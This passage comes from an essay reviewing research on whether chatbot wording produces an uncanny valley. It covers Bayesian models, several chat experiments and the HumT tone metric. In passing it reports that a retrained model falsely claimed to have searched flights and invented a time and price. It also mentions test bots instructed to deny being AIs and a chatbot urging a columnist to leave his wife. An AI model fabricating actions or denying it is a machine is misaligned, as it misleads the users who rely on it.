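Here *F*[*S*] is the affinity an observer feels for a thing *S*, *p*(*S*) is how common such things are, *V*[*S*] is "perceptual tension", and *k* is the observer's sensitivity to that tension. Under this formula, people like a common thing unless its features conflict.

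Tension arises because categories distort perception. A listener who hears a slightly odd vowel tends to hear it as closer to a normal vowel than it was, and the less clearly the sound comes through, the stronger this pull becomes. Let *D* be the distance by which the pull shifts a cue, which is the perceived value minus the true one. The tension is the variance of these shifts across the cues:

$$V=E[D^2]-(E[D])^2$$

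If all the cues shift by the same amount, the tension is zero. It grows when one cue shifts and another stays put.

*A Bayesian Model of the Uncanny Valley Effect* (Ueyama, 2015) supplied numbers for a version with two cues, which can be applied to an invented case. Suppose a robot's face and voice are both 0.7 on a scale from 0 (machine) to 1 (human). The observer sees the face in poor light, with a typical error of 0.2, but hears the voice clearly, with an error of 0.05. The observer has a narrow category for humans, centred on 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a broad category for everything else, centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Before seeing or hearing anything, the observer thinks the two categories are equally likely.

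1. The blurred face has a 49% chance of belonging to a human. If it does, the observer's best estimate of its likeness is 0.98, and if not, 0.67. The weighted average is 0.825, so the face shifts by +0.125.
2. The clear voice has only a 0.1% chance of being human. The observer perceives it as 0.698, a shift of −0.002.
3. The average shift is about 0.062, and each cue is about 0.063 away from it. Squaring this gives a tension of 0.0040.
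4. Ueyama sets *k* at 150, so the observer's affinity falls by 150 × 0.0040, or 0.60.
5. The average of *p*(*S*) for the two cues is 0.52, which leaves an affinity of 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08.

The table repeats the calculation for other robots. The values of *p*(*S*) are probability densities, so they can be greater than 1.

| True likeness of face and voice | Perceived face | Perceived voice | *p*(*S*) | Loss from tension | Affinity |
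|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 | −0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2.14 | 0.01 | 2.13 |

Affinity declines between 0.4 and 0.7 and then recovers, as in Mori's graph. The face and voice are equally human in every row, so they conflict only because the observer is surer about one than the other.

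The valley also depends on the choice of *k*. If *k* were 20, the robot at 0.7 would score 0.44 and the one at 0.4 would score 0.38, so the dip would disappear. The model shows how a valley could arise, but confirming that one exists requires measuring real people's reactions.

*Familiar faces rendered strange* (Chattopadhyay and MacDorman, 2016), a study with 365 participants, revised the formula because the original could not explain why mismatches matter in faces but not in washing machines. It replaced *p*(*S*) with participants' ratings of how familiar each image looked. The revised model closely matched the eeriness ratings for human faces. Some of this agreement may come from the similar wording of the questions, since the familiarity scale ran from "rarely seen" to "common" and the eeriness scale from "ordinary" to "creepy".

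Chattopadhyay and MacDorman also object that familiar things can be boring. By Moore's formula, people should like a stock phrase more as it becomes more common, but chatbot users who are tired of hearing "Great question!" like it less.

### What the explanations mean for text

Each explanation has a possible counterpart in writing, and each suggests a different remedy.

| Explanation | Possible example in text | What should reduce the eeriness |
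|---|---|---|
| Uncertain category | A message that could be from a person or a program | Saying which it is |
| Mismatched cues | "I know how much a broken leg hurts" from a speaker known to have no body, or perfect grammar in casual chat | Making the cues agree, in either direction |
| Attributed feeling | "I'm so excited for you to try it!", read by someone who half believes it | Convincing the reader that the program feels nothing |
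| Moore's model | Sympathy that a person or a program could have written, beside a clear sign that it was a program | Making the two cues equally clear |

Uncertainty about whether one is talking to a person or a program is the least plausible explanation for the dislike of the assistant voice, because people who open ChatGPT know that it is a program. It fits an unlabelled customer-service chat or a suspicious message on a dating site much better.

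Mismatched cues are a more promising explanation, but the two examples in the table differ. Perfect grammar in a chat full of slang is a mismatch within the text, like real eyes in artificial skin. People also write this way. Someone who ends every text message with a full stop may seem stiff, but few people would find them eerie. If readers react to a chatbot in the same way, the problem is an unsuitable register rather than an uncanny valley.

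In the broken-leg example, the sentence is ordinary, but it conflicts with something the reader knows about the speaker. Viewers in the face experiments didn't need this kind of knowledge, because they could see both of the conflicting features in the image.

Attributed feeling also depends on what the reader believes. It could explain the unease of a user who suspects that the chatbot really is excited about the egg, but not the irritation of a user who is sure it isn't and objects to the sentence as false.

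### Does the valley need something to see or hear?

Two researchers interviewed for the National Geographic article *The uncanny valley, explained* (Mesa, 2023) disagreed about whether the valley extends to chatbots. Karl MacDorman, who helped translate Mori's essay and carried out several of the experiments above, thinks it does not. He described people's reaction to a computer-animated baby in a 1988 video as "very visceral, automatic, and uncontrolled", whereas he thinks unease about a chatbot comes from deliberation. Dawid Ratajczyk, of Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, considers the two reactions the same and believes any artificial agent can provoke them.

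Mori's example of the prosthetic hand gives each of them some support. The eerie feeling comes when a person *realises* that the hand is artificial, so knowledge plays a part. But the realisation comes from the hand's cold, limp grip, and a chatbot has nothing comparable.

MacDorman's division between automatic perception and deliberate thought also doesn't fit reading well. A fluent reader notices a wrong word immediately, often before working out what is wrong with it, and an oddly intimate sentence might jar just as quickly. He and Chattopadhyay favour the theory that mismatched cues feel eerie because an expectation in the brain fails, and readers have expectations about wording too. But they also suggest that people react so strongly to human replicas partly because the brain has areas specialised for faces and bodies, which a paragraph would not engage in the same way. Mesa also mentions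 some brain-imaging evidence that automatic and deliberate reactions use different parts of the brain, although both could still lead to the same feeling.

The best evidence for Ratajczyk's side is a 2017 experiment by Jan-Philipp Stein and Peter Ohler. Participants found virtual characters eerier if they believed an AI rather than a person controlled them, even though the characters looked the same.

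Ratajczyk's own results suggest otherwise. He put 116 people in virtual reality with a character that looked either robotic or human, and told them that either an AI or another person was controlling it. Participants found the character eerier when it looked robotic, but their belief about what controlled it had no reliable effect on eeriness. They liked the character less when its appearance did not match its supposed controller, as when an AI had a human body, but they did not find it eerier. This mismatch is the closest parallel here to a known machine expressing sympathy.

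In another study, Ratajczyk analysed 224,544 YouTube comments about 33 robots. Commenters used eerie words such as "creepy" more often for robots that were more humanlike overall. A valley-shaped pattern appeared only when he compared the robots by their facial features, which text does not have. Ratajczyk also told Mesa about a study in which text chatbots seemed less creepy than chatbots with a humanlike avatar. This suggests that a visible body adds eeriness, but not that text has its own valley.

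Ratajczyk's claim is also easier to confirm than Mori's. A single creepy message shows that a chatbot can be creepy, but it can't confirm Mori's hypothesis, which is about how affinity changes as human likeness increases. The chatbot that told a New York Times columnist to leave his wife was certainly unsettling, but so is a human stranger who writes the same thing.

On present evidence, MacDorman is probably right that the effect in faces is mainly perceptual, but he has not shown that text cannot produce a similar one. To test this, researchers could show people one-line chatbot replies briefly and ask for an immediate rating of eeriness. MacDorman and Chattopadhyay set a similar limit in their sorting task, giving people at most three seconds per image to discourage deliberation. If the eeriness appeared only when readers had time to reflect, MacDorman's distinction would hold.

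### What a study of text would have to show

A study of the uncanny valley in text would first need a measure of human likeness that doesn't depend on a body. Text alone can seem human. In the 1960s, people who used the chatbot Eliza through a screen and keyboard confided in it, and objected when its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, wanted to publish the conversations.

*Hints of Uncanny Utterances in a Disrupted Interaction Continuum* (Occhiuto and Garzotto, 2020) proposes measuring human likeness by counting features of a conversation, such as its length, how often the speakers take turns, how often a sentence recurs, and how many of the things mentioned are unknown to one side. It includes no ratings of eeriness. Most of these counts also describe how well the two sides understand each other, and a modern assistant could do well on them without sounding like a particular person. It would be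 more direct to ask readers how much each reply sounds like one particular person speaking, which is what human-like tone means here.

The replies would have to range from the style of an error message to messages that people wrote. *Chikamatsu, Mori, and the uncanny valley* (MacDorman, 2025) reports that Mori thought androids could never become indistinguishable from people. A written reply can be indistinguishable from one a person wrote, so researchers can test the far side of the valley with existing material.

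Testing too few levels of human likeness would give a misleading answer. A curve that rises, falls and rises again changes direction twice, so tracing it takes at least four levels, and locating the low point takes many more. In the face data from Mathur and colleagues, someone who compared only a very mechanical face with one at the bottom of the valley would find that liking fell from −18 to −67, and conclude that human likeness reduces liking. Someone who compared only the bottom with the most human faces would see a rise from −67 to 60 and conclude the opposite. A study that compares one plain reply with one chatty reply has the same problem, because it tests only two levels.

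The replies would have to differ only in how human they seem. Mathur and colleagues used only neutral faces because a smile can make a face seem both more human and more likeable. Praise could do the same in text, so the more human replies should not be more flattering. They should not be longer or more accurate either. All participants should receive the same information about who wrote the replies, since beliefs about the author may affect how eerie the replies seem.

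Liking would then have to fall and recover as the tone became more human-like. A fall with no recovery would mean that people prefer less human replies. Even a complete valley in liking would not be enough to show an uncanny valley, because people dislike things for many reasons. Chattopadhyay and MacDorman point out that audiences dislike villains whether or not they look eerie. They also cite an earlier study in which human likeness and likability correlated at 0.73, so a question about liking may partly measure human likeness, which is already the horizontal axis.

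A study therefore needs separate questions about eeriness. The scale that MacDorman and Chattopadhyay used runs from "ordinary" to "creepy", from "plain" to "weird" and from "predictable" to "eerie". A user who finds the assistant voice boring would probably choose "ordinary", "plain" and "predictable", which would record almost no eeriness. Annoyance and distrust have no obvious place on this scale, so the study would have to ask about them separately. If eeriness peaked where liking was lowest, that would support an uncanny valley in text, but if only annoyance peaked there, flattery or padding would be a more likely cause.

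## Do experiments find an uncanny valley in chat?

No published experiment seems to have shown a full uncanny valley in the wording of chatbot replies. Some chatbots strike people as eerie or strange, but in several studies the cause was an animated face or the belief that a machine was speaking. Researchers have seldom varied the wording alone. When they have, they compared two or three chatbots, too few to show liking rise, fall and then recover.

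### Chatbots with faces

Ciechanowski, Przegalinska and colleagues (2019), in *In the shades of the uncanny valley*, compared a text chatbot with one that had a talking avatar. They measured people's bodily reactions and asked them about the experience. The text chatbot produced fewer signs of an uncanny effect, which fits MacDorman's view that the effect occurs only when there is something to see.

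Two later experiments at Tilburg University compared avatars that differed more from each other. In a master's thesis titled *The Uncanny Valley*, Van Lierop (2021) had 165 people talk to a customer-service chatbot about a faulty heating system. Half saw a realistic 3D face that blinked, smiled and nodded, and the other half saw a still cartoon. Participants then rated the chatbot on scales between opposites such as "reassuring" and "eerie". Average eeriness was 4.05 with the realistic face and 2.83 with the cartoon.

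Van Lierop also varied the chatbot's style. In the formal version, the chatbot asked, "Can you tell if the bottom of the heater is getting warm?" In the informal version, it first said "Brrr… That is annoying", with an emoji, before asking about the bottom of the heater. The informal style is close to the assistant voice because the chatbot sympathizes with a discomfort it has never felt. Van Lierop expected this style to make the realistic face less eerie, but it made no reliable difference.

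That result is limited evidence about wording, because Van Lierop reported whether style changed the effect of the face, but not whether the informal replies were eerier overall than the formal ones. The informal replies also didn't address people by name or ask at the end whether they had more questions, both habits of conversational customer service, so the experiment did not test closing offers.

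The eerier people found Van Lierop's chatbot, the less they trusted it and the less satisfied they were. Song and Shin (2024), in *Uncanny Valley Effects on Chatbot Trust, Purchase Intention, and Adoption Intention*, found the same link between eeriness and trust among 185 people who shopped for a laptop with a chatbot's help. People who trusted the chatbot less were also less willing to buy the laptop or use the chatbot again. The effect of the realistic avatar depended on whether it had a celebrity's face, which is hard to explain by human likeness alone.

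In both experiments, the realistic avatar moved but the cartoon did not. Mori expected movement to deepen the valley, so the eeriness could have come from the realism, the movement or both. Each experiment also tested only two levels of human likeness, which is too few to show a curve.

Reitter (2026), in *Conformity, Comfortability, and Chatbots*, a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, came much closer to testing the whole curve. In the first experiment, 83 people rated the human likeness of 50 profile pictures from 0% (an industrial robot) to 100% (a healthy human). In the second, new participants each chatted with DeepSeek-v3.2, a Chinese language model, behind one of these pictures, and rated how much they liked the chatbot. Reitter then looked for a curve of the form

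$$L=b_0+b_1h+b_2h^2+b_3h^3$$

where *L* is liking and *h* is the human likeness of the picture. A cubic curve like this can change direction twice, so with a positive *b*<sub>3</sub> it can rise, fall and rise again. A straight line cannot change direction, and a quadratic curve can do so only once. Reitter found no cubic relationship, and so no sign of Mori's curve.

A positive *b*<sub>3</sub> would not have proved there was a valley either. The curve dips only if its slope, *b*<sub>1</sub> + 2*b*<sub>2</sub>*h* + 3*b*<sub>3</sub>*h*<sup>2</sup>, is zero at two points, which requires *b*<sub>2</sub><sup>2</sup> to be greater than 3*b*<sub>1</sub>*b*<sub>3</sub>. Otherwise liking keeps rising and only levels off in the middle. The dip would also have to fall within the range of pictures people saw.

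Reitter's pictures may not have covered that range. Reitter used artistic renderings because companion chatbots seldom use photographs, so the most human end of the scale was probably missing. Reitter also measured liking instead of eeriness. The negative result is therefore modest evidence that ordinary profile pictures don't create a valley in liking during a short chat.

In the same thesis, the content of the messages correlated more strongly with how much participants liked the chatbot than any other feature they rated. Part of that correlation may be a halo effect, in which people who like a chatbot rate everything about it highly. Even so, the finding suggests that researchers who want to explain the dislike of chatbots should spend more time studying the words.

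### Who people think is speaking

In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) had 92 participants watch two digital characters have an emotional conversation in virtual reality. According to ZME Science's *The uncanny valley of the mind*, the characters talked about the hot weather, and the woman complained about her lack of free time and a friend who was late. The characters' appearance and words were the same for every participant, but the researchers told some that people controlled the characters and others that a computer did. They also varied whether they described the conversation as scripted or as the characters' own.

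Participants found the scene eeriest when they believed the characters were AIs acting on their own. An autonomous machine that shows sympathy seems to understand feelings, while a scripted one is only playing a recording. This supports the idea that people feel uneasy because they attribute feelings to the machine.

Stein and Ohler call the effect an "uncanny valley of mind". It differs from Mori's valley because participants rated the characters as equally human-like whatever they believed about them, so eeriness changed while human-likeness, Mori's horizontal axis, did not. The experiment also differs from chat because the characters were talking to each other, not to the participants. A chatbot's "I'm so excited for you to try it!" is addressed to the user, which could make the sympathy more welcome or more unsettling.

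People can also respond badly to a machine they have only read about, without seeing a face or body. *mind reading machines* reports two experiments, with 335 and 536 participants, in which people read short descriptions of robots that could detect either thoughts or emotions. They reacted worse to the robots that detected thoughts. But many people would find that ability intrusive, so the reaction is not evidence about a chatbot's tone.

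Skjuve, Haugstveit and colleagues (2019), in *Help! Is My Chatbot Falling into the Uncanny Valley?*, used an actual text chat to test the effect of believing that a chat partner is a person or a chatbot. In 2017, they had 28 people in Norway make small talk with "Ann" for about 15 minutes. Half of them chatted with Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several prizes for human-like conversation, and the other half with one of the researchers. The researchers misled half of each group about which Ann they had. The researcher who passed on Mitsuku's messages edited those that revealed it was a machine. The table shows the average ratings from the seven people in each condition.

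| Who was writing | What participants believed | Pleasantness (1–10) | Human likeness (1–5) | Affinity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 4.00 | 2.47 | 3.32 |
| Chatbot | Human | 5.71 | 2.52 | 3.25 |
| Human | Chatbot | 7.71 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| Human | Human | 7.29 | 3.38 | 2.96 |

Skjuve and colleagues expected the deceived participants to like Ann less, because a speaker who does not quite fit either category should seem uncanny. But what participants believed made no reliable difference on any of the three measures. Participants did find conversations with the human more pleasant than those with the chatbot.

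Participants in the third row thought they were talking to a chatbot that wrote exactly like a person, which is about as close to human as a known machine can get. They gave the highest average ratings on all three scales, though they should have been uneasy if a machine that is too human were off-putting. With seven people in the group, this is only weak evidence against a valley.

Participants also explained their reactions in more ordinary terms than the hypothesis would suggest. People who talked to Mitsuku complained of cryptic and irrelevant answers, and one called the conversation "messy and annoying". Eight of the 14 who talked to the human complained that she was slow. Skjuve and colleagues thought the wait for a reply was the closest thing to an uncanny experience in their study, because people did not know what would happen next. The researchers did not ask about eeriness directly,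 so they may have missed some of it.

They concluded that text chatbots were still too unlike humans for an uncanny valley to matter. That was reasonable for Mitsuku, but it no longer holds for language models. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, showed 1,095 people discussions that mixed posts by humans with posts by GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 Chat. Asked to pick out the bots, participants were right about only 42% of the posts. Most of their mistakes were in taking bot posts for human ones.

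Participants also rated how comfortable they felt while reading, from a lowest answer of "extremely uneasy, anxious, or distressed". This scale comes closer to measuring eeriness than a question about liking would. Participants were less comfortable with posts they thought bots had written than with posts they thought humans had written, and the researchers interpreted this as an uncanny valley in text.

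There are simpler explanations. The participants knew that bots were posing as people in the discussions, and they may have disliked the deception. They may also have marked a post as a bot's because something about it bothered them. Neither explanation involves a drop in liking for bots that seem almost human. The study also didn't measure degrees of human likeness, since participants could only choose between "bot" and "human".

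The size of the gap is also uncertain. Participants could answer only from 1 to 5, but the regression results for these answers include a category 0. People who thought every post was human never saw the question about bots. If the researchers recorded these missing answers as 0 and included them in the averages, the bots would seem less comfortable to read than they were. The 54 people who identified every post correctly in at least one discussion still reported some difference in comfort, so such an error probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

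If the text itself had been uncanny, the posts should have bothered even people who did not know a bot had written them. A better analysis would compare how comfortable participants were with undetected bot posts and with human posts. That comparison is difficult in this study because participants gave one rating for everything they thought a human had written.

### A chatbot with instructions to be uncanny

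Kishnani (2025) tested the valley in text most directly, in an MIT master's thesis also called *The Uncanny Valley*. Sixty people, recruited mainly from among MIT graduate students, each had a five-minute text conversation on a topic of their choice. Twenty talked to an "uncanny" bot, 20 to a human-like bot and 20 to Kishnani herself. They did not know which they would get.

Both bots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions. Kishnani told the uncanny bot, "Converse like you are human but not quite. Be in the uncanny valley." She told the other to converse like a human and to act as though it could eat, see, smell, breathe, touch and hear. She barred both from admitting they were AIs, using words such as "assist" and "help", or writing more than 50 words at a time.

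Afterwards, participants said whether they thought they had talked to a human. They also filled in the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of questions about robots. Its 1-to-5 scales include anthropomorphism (how human the partner seemed) and animacy (how alive it seemed).

| | Uncanny bot | Human-like bot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who thought it was human | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
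| Anthropomorphism | 2.20 | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| Animacy | 2.64 | 3.45 | 3.58 |
| Likeability | 3.37 | 4.07 | 4.13 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.07 | 3.62 | 3.94 |
| Perceived safety | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.82 |

Kishnani concludes that the uncanny valley exists in text, because people liked the uncanny bot least. But liking rose with human likeness, and the uncanny bot was the least human of the three in both the ratings and the participants' guesses.

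The results do not rule out a valley, because the uncanny bot could be at the bottom of one and the other two on the slope out of it. To test this, Kishnani would have needed a fourth chatbot that was plainly mechanical, such as one that gave only bare facts, like a timetable. If people had liked that chatbot more than the uncanny one, the results would have shown a dip.

The safety ratings are another problem for Kishnani's conclusion. The questionnaire has no scale for eeriness, and the nearest substitute is perceived safety, which covers how secure and comfortable people felt. An eerie chatbot should have scored badly on it, but the uncanny bot scored 2.80, close to the human-like bot's 2.88 and the human's 2.82.

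Kishnani states that the uncanny bot did worse on every measure by more than chance would usually produce. The reported tests support this for an overall score but not for each measure, and the safety scores differed by only 0.02 or 0.08 points. People liked the uncanny bot less but did not clearly feel less at ease with it, though groups of 20 are too small to rule out a slight difference in comfort.

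Participants' comments make it fairly clear that they disliked how the uncanny bot talked. They found its language "flowery", formal and stiff, with long words that nobody would use in a casual chat. Some noticed that its perfect grammar clashed with their own informal messages. The bot often brought up existence and the cosmos, and it opened one conversation with "It's curious you're here. What strange thoughts could we possibly exchange today?" Participants would probably also have given low ratings to a human stranger who talked like this.

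Kishnani asked GPT-4o to be uncanny, and it did so by writing in a mystical, poetic style. The experiment shows that people dislike this deliberate performance, but not whether they would react the same way to an ordinary assistant that is meant to be helpful and sounds slightly wrong by accident.

The human-like bot is a better test of whether text becomes eerie when something people know is a machine makes human claims. It had instructions to claim human senses, and 14 of the 20 people who talked to it recognised that it was an AI, yet it was almost as popular as the human. The bot may not have mentioned its senses in every conversation, and some participants may have decided whether it was an AI only when asked, so the result is only suggestive evidence against the idea that any pretence of being human puts people off.

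Grundke et al. (2024) note that hardly any robots are human-like enough to show whether liking recovers on the far side of the valley. Kishnani got around this problem by writing the most human replies herself, but she knew what the experiment was supposed to show. She avoided revealing anything about herself and kept asking questions. Some participants thought her formal language, including the word "albeit", was typical of AI, and 12 of the 20 took her for a machine.

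In *AI or Human?* (2025), people talked to a robot controlled by either a language model or a hidden human operator. The human operators sounded more formal than the model, and participants often misidentified them. A person following a research protocol may therefore be a poor example of a fully human voice. In Kishnani's study, the human scored only 3.38 out of 5 for anthropomorphism, so the study did not test the top of the scale.

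Timing could also have affected the ratings. Kishnani delayed the bots' replies to match her own typing speed of 43 words a minute, so a 50-word message took about 70 seconds. This prevented instant answers from revealing that they were bots, but participants in all three groups still complained about the timing. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) reports that people found an AI writing tool more human-like when its text appeared at a slow or medium speed than when it appeared quickly. If longer replies also arrive later, the effects of length and delay are hard to separate.

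### When human-like text feels stranger

*When to dehumanize a chatbot* (Buechele, 2025), a master's thesis from Salzburg, reports the opposite pattern to Kishnani's. In an online experiment, people talked to either a human-like or a machine-like chatbot. The more human the chatbot seemed to them, the stranger they found it. The effect was stronger among older people and those who tend to attribute human traits to things.

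Together, the two studies don't establish a complete valley, although Buechele's chatbots could be on the way down into it and Kishnani's on the way up. The studies used different questions and different chatbots, and nobody knows where Buechele's human-like chatbot would have come on Kishnani's scale. Buechele also measured how strange people found the chatbots, not how much they liked them, and a person can enjoy talking to a chatbot they find strange.

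Taken alone, Buechele's result is a straight line, with no sign that the strangeness goes away as the chatbot becomes more human. It supports Mori's curve less well than it supports the idea that people become uneasy when they attribute feelings to a chatbot. People who readily see a mind in a chatbot would then have more reason to find it unsettling. The finding also suggests that averages may hide considerable differences between users, because the same reply could seem eerie to one person and unremarkable to another.

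Such a conflict is not surprising. *The Adaptation Paradox* (2025), a study of companion chatbots, cites earlier evidence that the benefits of human-like cues are often small and depend heavily on context. A cue that makes small talk more pleasant may seem out of place in a technical answer.

Interviews give a better idea of what people mean when they call text unsettling. In *It Felt a Bit Eerie* (2026), participants wrote with an AI agent that behaved like a human. One found it "almost a little bit unsettling" that an AI would imitate a human giving corrections. Another worried that a more human tool might replace people. Participants also mentioned feeling judged, overloaded and distracted, although some saw advantages in the agent's social presence.

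These participants used the language of the uncanny valley, though they had no robot in front of them. But most of their reasons concerned the agent's purpose. They generally agreed that they wanted a tool for this task and that a tool need not seem human. The participant who feared replacement would probably have objected even more to a perfect imitation of a human, whereas Mori's hypothesis predicts that the unease would disappear.

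*Dehumanizing Machines* (2025) asked people how they felt about human-like AI text and had them edit examples to make them less human. One participant wrote, "It is uncanny, even infantilizing." These are different faults, since the first means disturbingly close to human and the second means talking down to an adult, which humans also do. Other participants found human-like text friendlier and easier to relate to. These remarks show that text can seem uncanny to some readers, but not that it seems less uncanny once it sounds fully human.

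### Ordinary assistant replies

None of these experiments tested the default voice of ChatGPT or Claude. Mitsuku was a small-talk chatbot, Van Lierop's heating adviser followed a script, and Reitter's chatbot played an acquaintance. Kishnani banned "assist" and "help", two of the assistant voice's most typical words. Researchers have not yet tested whether people find "Great question!" or a closing offer of more help eerie.

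The uncanny valley could explain the dislike of these replies only if the replies were near its bottom and users preferred both a plainer voice and a more human one. There is reasonable evidence that users prefer a more human voice. In a study in Norway, people liked conversation better when a human wrote it, and in one at MIT, they liked it better when a bot imitated a human well. The evidence that a plainer voice would be less eerie comes mainly from Buechele and a few comments in interviews.

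The uncanny valley therefore probably explains only a small part of the dislike. It is most likely to apply to users who half believe that a chatbot has feelings, and to sentences that claim such feelings, like the assistant's excitement about the egg. It explains very little about why people dislike empty hedges or restated questions, which no participant in these studies called eerie. Even when participants complained about the bot that was supposed to be uncanny, they mostly cited its pompous wording, stiffness and slow replies.

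## Do people prefer replies that sound less human?

In the largest comparison so far, people slightly preferred replies that sounded less human. But the replies they rejected were often also wordy, evasive or wrong, so they may have been choosing the better answer rather than the plainer tone. Studies that asked people what they wanted, or let them set a chatbot's tone themselves, found more demand for human-sounding replies, mostly outside technical work.

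### A score for human-like tone

*HUMT DUMT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) proposed a single score, HumT, for how human a text sounds. It compares how well the text fits after "he said" or "she said", which introduce a person's words, with how well it fits after "it said". Counting friendly phrases would miss much of what makes a text sound human.

The probabilities come from GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. For a text *s*, the score is

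$$T(s)=\ln\frac{P(\text{He said } s)+P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

To score "Hello!", GPT-2 calculates the probabilities of the sentences "He said Hello!", "She said Hello!" and "It said Hello!". The probabilities in the table are invented to show the arithmetic, but the real scores for a greeting and for computer code have the same signs as the scores in this example.

| Text | "He said" | "She said" | "It said" | Ratio | Score |
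|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello!" | 5 in a million | 4 in a million | 6 in a million | 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 | 0.41 |
| A line of code | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 4 in a million | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | −0.69 |

Cheng and colleagues repeat each calculation 100 times and average the results. They use only the first 300 characters of a text, or about 50 words, so the score for a long chatbot reply covers the preamble but not the closing offer.

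To check the measure, four students labelled 60 chatbot replies and 60 web texts as human-like or not. They mostly agreed, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores. The students were working on closely related research, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of what sounds human. The measure also ranks larger collections sensibly, with people's answers scoring higher than chatbots' answers to the same questions, and chatbots' answers scoring higher than ordinary web pages. Cheng and colleagues conclude that chatbots get their human-like tone from the later stages of training, not from the web text they learn from first.

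Replies tend to score higher when they use more pronouns, especially "I", and warm words, and lower when they use long words, long sentences and analytical language. A chatbot could seem human in other ways, such as by following a difficult argument, without scoring highly.

### Preferred replies scored lower

Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to more than 400,000 examples from five datasets that record which reply to a prompt was preferred. LMSys contains votes from the website Chatbot Arena. PRISM contains the choices of 1,500 participants from 75 countries, many of whom asked about controversial subjects. HH-RLHF comes from Anthropic, and Stanford Human Preferences consists of comments people wrote on Reddit. GPT-4 made the judgements in UltraFeedback, so that dataset shows a model's preferences rather than users'.

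The preferred replies had lower average scores in all five. The difference was largest in PRISM, where rejected replies averaged about 0.08 and preferred ones 0.04. Because HumT is a natural logarithm, these scores correspond to ratios of about 1.08 and 1.04, so the preferred replies were about 4% less human-like.

That 4% is a difference between averages, so it doesn't measure how often people chose the less human reply. With so many examples, even a difference too small for readers to notice would be statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues elsewhere treat a gap of 0.02 between two replies as substantial, but nobody has tested how large a gap must be for readers to notice it.

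When someone simply said hello, the preferred reply was instead 3% more human-like on average, though this difference could easily be due to chance. In LMSys, Cheng and colleagues sorted the prompts into ten topics, including life advice and creative writing. The preferred replies were less human-like in every topic, and the difference was large enough to be reliable in all but maths.

### Closeness, status and servility

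Cheng and colleagues scored four other qualities by changing the words before the text, then calculated how closely each score correlated with HumT in chatbots' replies. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores always rise together in proportion, and −1 that one always falls as the other rises.

| Quality | Phrases that raise the score | Phrases that lower it | Correlation with HumT |
|---|---|---|---|
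| Social closeness | "My friend said", "My wife said" | "The stranger said" | 0.87 |
| Status | "He commanded", "He demanded" | "He pleaded", "He asked" | −0.80 |
| Femininity | "She said" | "He said" | 0.47 |
| Warmth | "The friend said", "The mentor said" | "The enemy said", "The dictator said" | 0.45 |

A human-like reply therefore tends to sound like someone close to the user but low in status. This may explain why users who complain of servility often complain of false friendliness too. A developer who wants a more personal assistant may add "I'd be happy to" and "Would you like me to", which also make the assistant sound like a subordinate. The preferred replies in the five datasets were higher in status and less close, less warm and less feminine, as we would expect if servility put people off.

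The scores measure servility only roughly, however. Since "he asked" is one of the low-status phrases, almost any question lowers the status score, including a doctor's "How long have you had the pain?" The four students also agreed less about status than about human-like tone. Part of the correlation with femininity comes from the method, because "she said" raises both scores. Cheng and colleagues still worry that assistants that sound both feminine and subordinate reinforce a stereotype about women.

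### A model trained to sound less human

Past choices can't show what would happen if a developer changed the tone, so Cheng and colleagues retrained a model, Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct. They collected 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred one had the lower HumT score, then used direct preference optimization to train the model to favor the preferred replies. They call the result DumT.

DumT's replies were less human-like than those of the original model and of a control model trained on 500 pairs chosen without regard to tone. DumT scored 0.70 on RewardBench, which tests whether a model can recognise the better of two replies, compared with 0.65 for the original.

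That improvement doesn't show that DumT gives better answers. In one set of maths questions from the test, 94% of the wrong answers contained the word "I" and almost none of the right ones did, so a model could do well just by avoiding "I". On one set of easy chat questions, DumT's score fell from 0.91 to 0.12, partly because the answers that count as correct there tend to be friendlier.

In the more important test, American online workers compared DumT's and the original model's replies to 500 prompts, chosen because DumT's reply was clearly less human-like. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. DumT won 40% of the comparisons and the original won 36%, with no winner in the rest. Two equally popular models would produce a gap at least this large, about 200 wins to 180, roughly a third of the time. DumT did best on prompts from PRISM (44% to 35%) and had almost no advantage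 on those from UltraFeedback (38% to 37%).

Most of the reasons participants gave for preferring DumT were of two kinds. The first was that its replies held more information for their length. DumT left out pleasantries, quips and follow-up questions, and participants called its replies "less wordy" and "more to the point". Sometimes it also gave more information overall. When a user called abortion murder and asked for the chatbot's thoughts, the original replied that it was not a medical professional and asked what the user thought, while DumT described the main positions in the debate.

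The second was honesty about what a machine can feel. A parent had asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, and the original reply began by saying it was sorry. One participant disliked "the AI implying that it's sorry since they do not feel things". Another, responding to an original reply that opened with "What a fascinating question!", objected to AI models that are patronising and "pretend to care".

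A few comments fit neither group. One participant found "What a great question!" too familiar as a reply to a question about why the sky is blue, saying it had "bestie vibes". Another preferred the original's answer about the history of computer chips, which also opened by praising the question, because it was "more human and friendly".

A low HumT score doesn't make a reply honest, either. DumT's reply to a request for the cheapest flight from Rome to Vienna claimed that it had searched and gave a departure time and a price, although the model couldn't look up flights. The participant who preferred this reply chose it because it was shorter.

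Cheng and colleagues also tried simply telling a model to sound less human. The replies were stilted, and people found them "robotic" and liked them less. This suggests that people who dislike the assistant voice don't want exaggeratedly robotic replies instead.

### Tone or a better answer?

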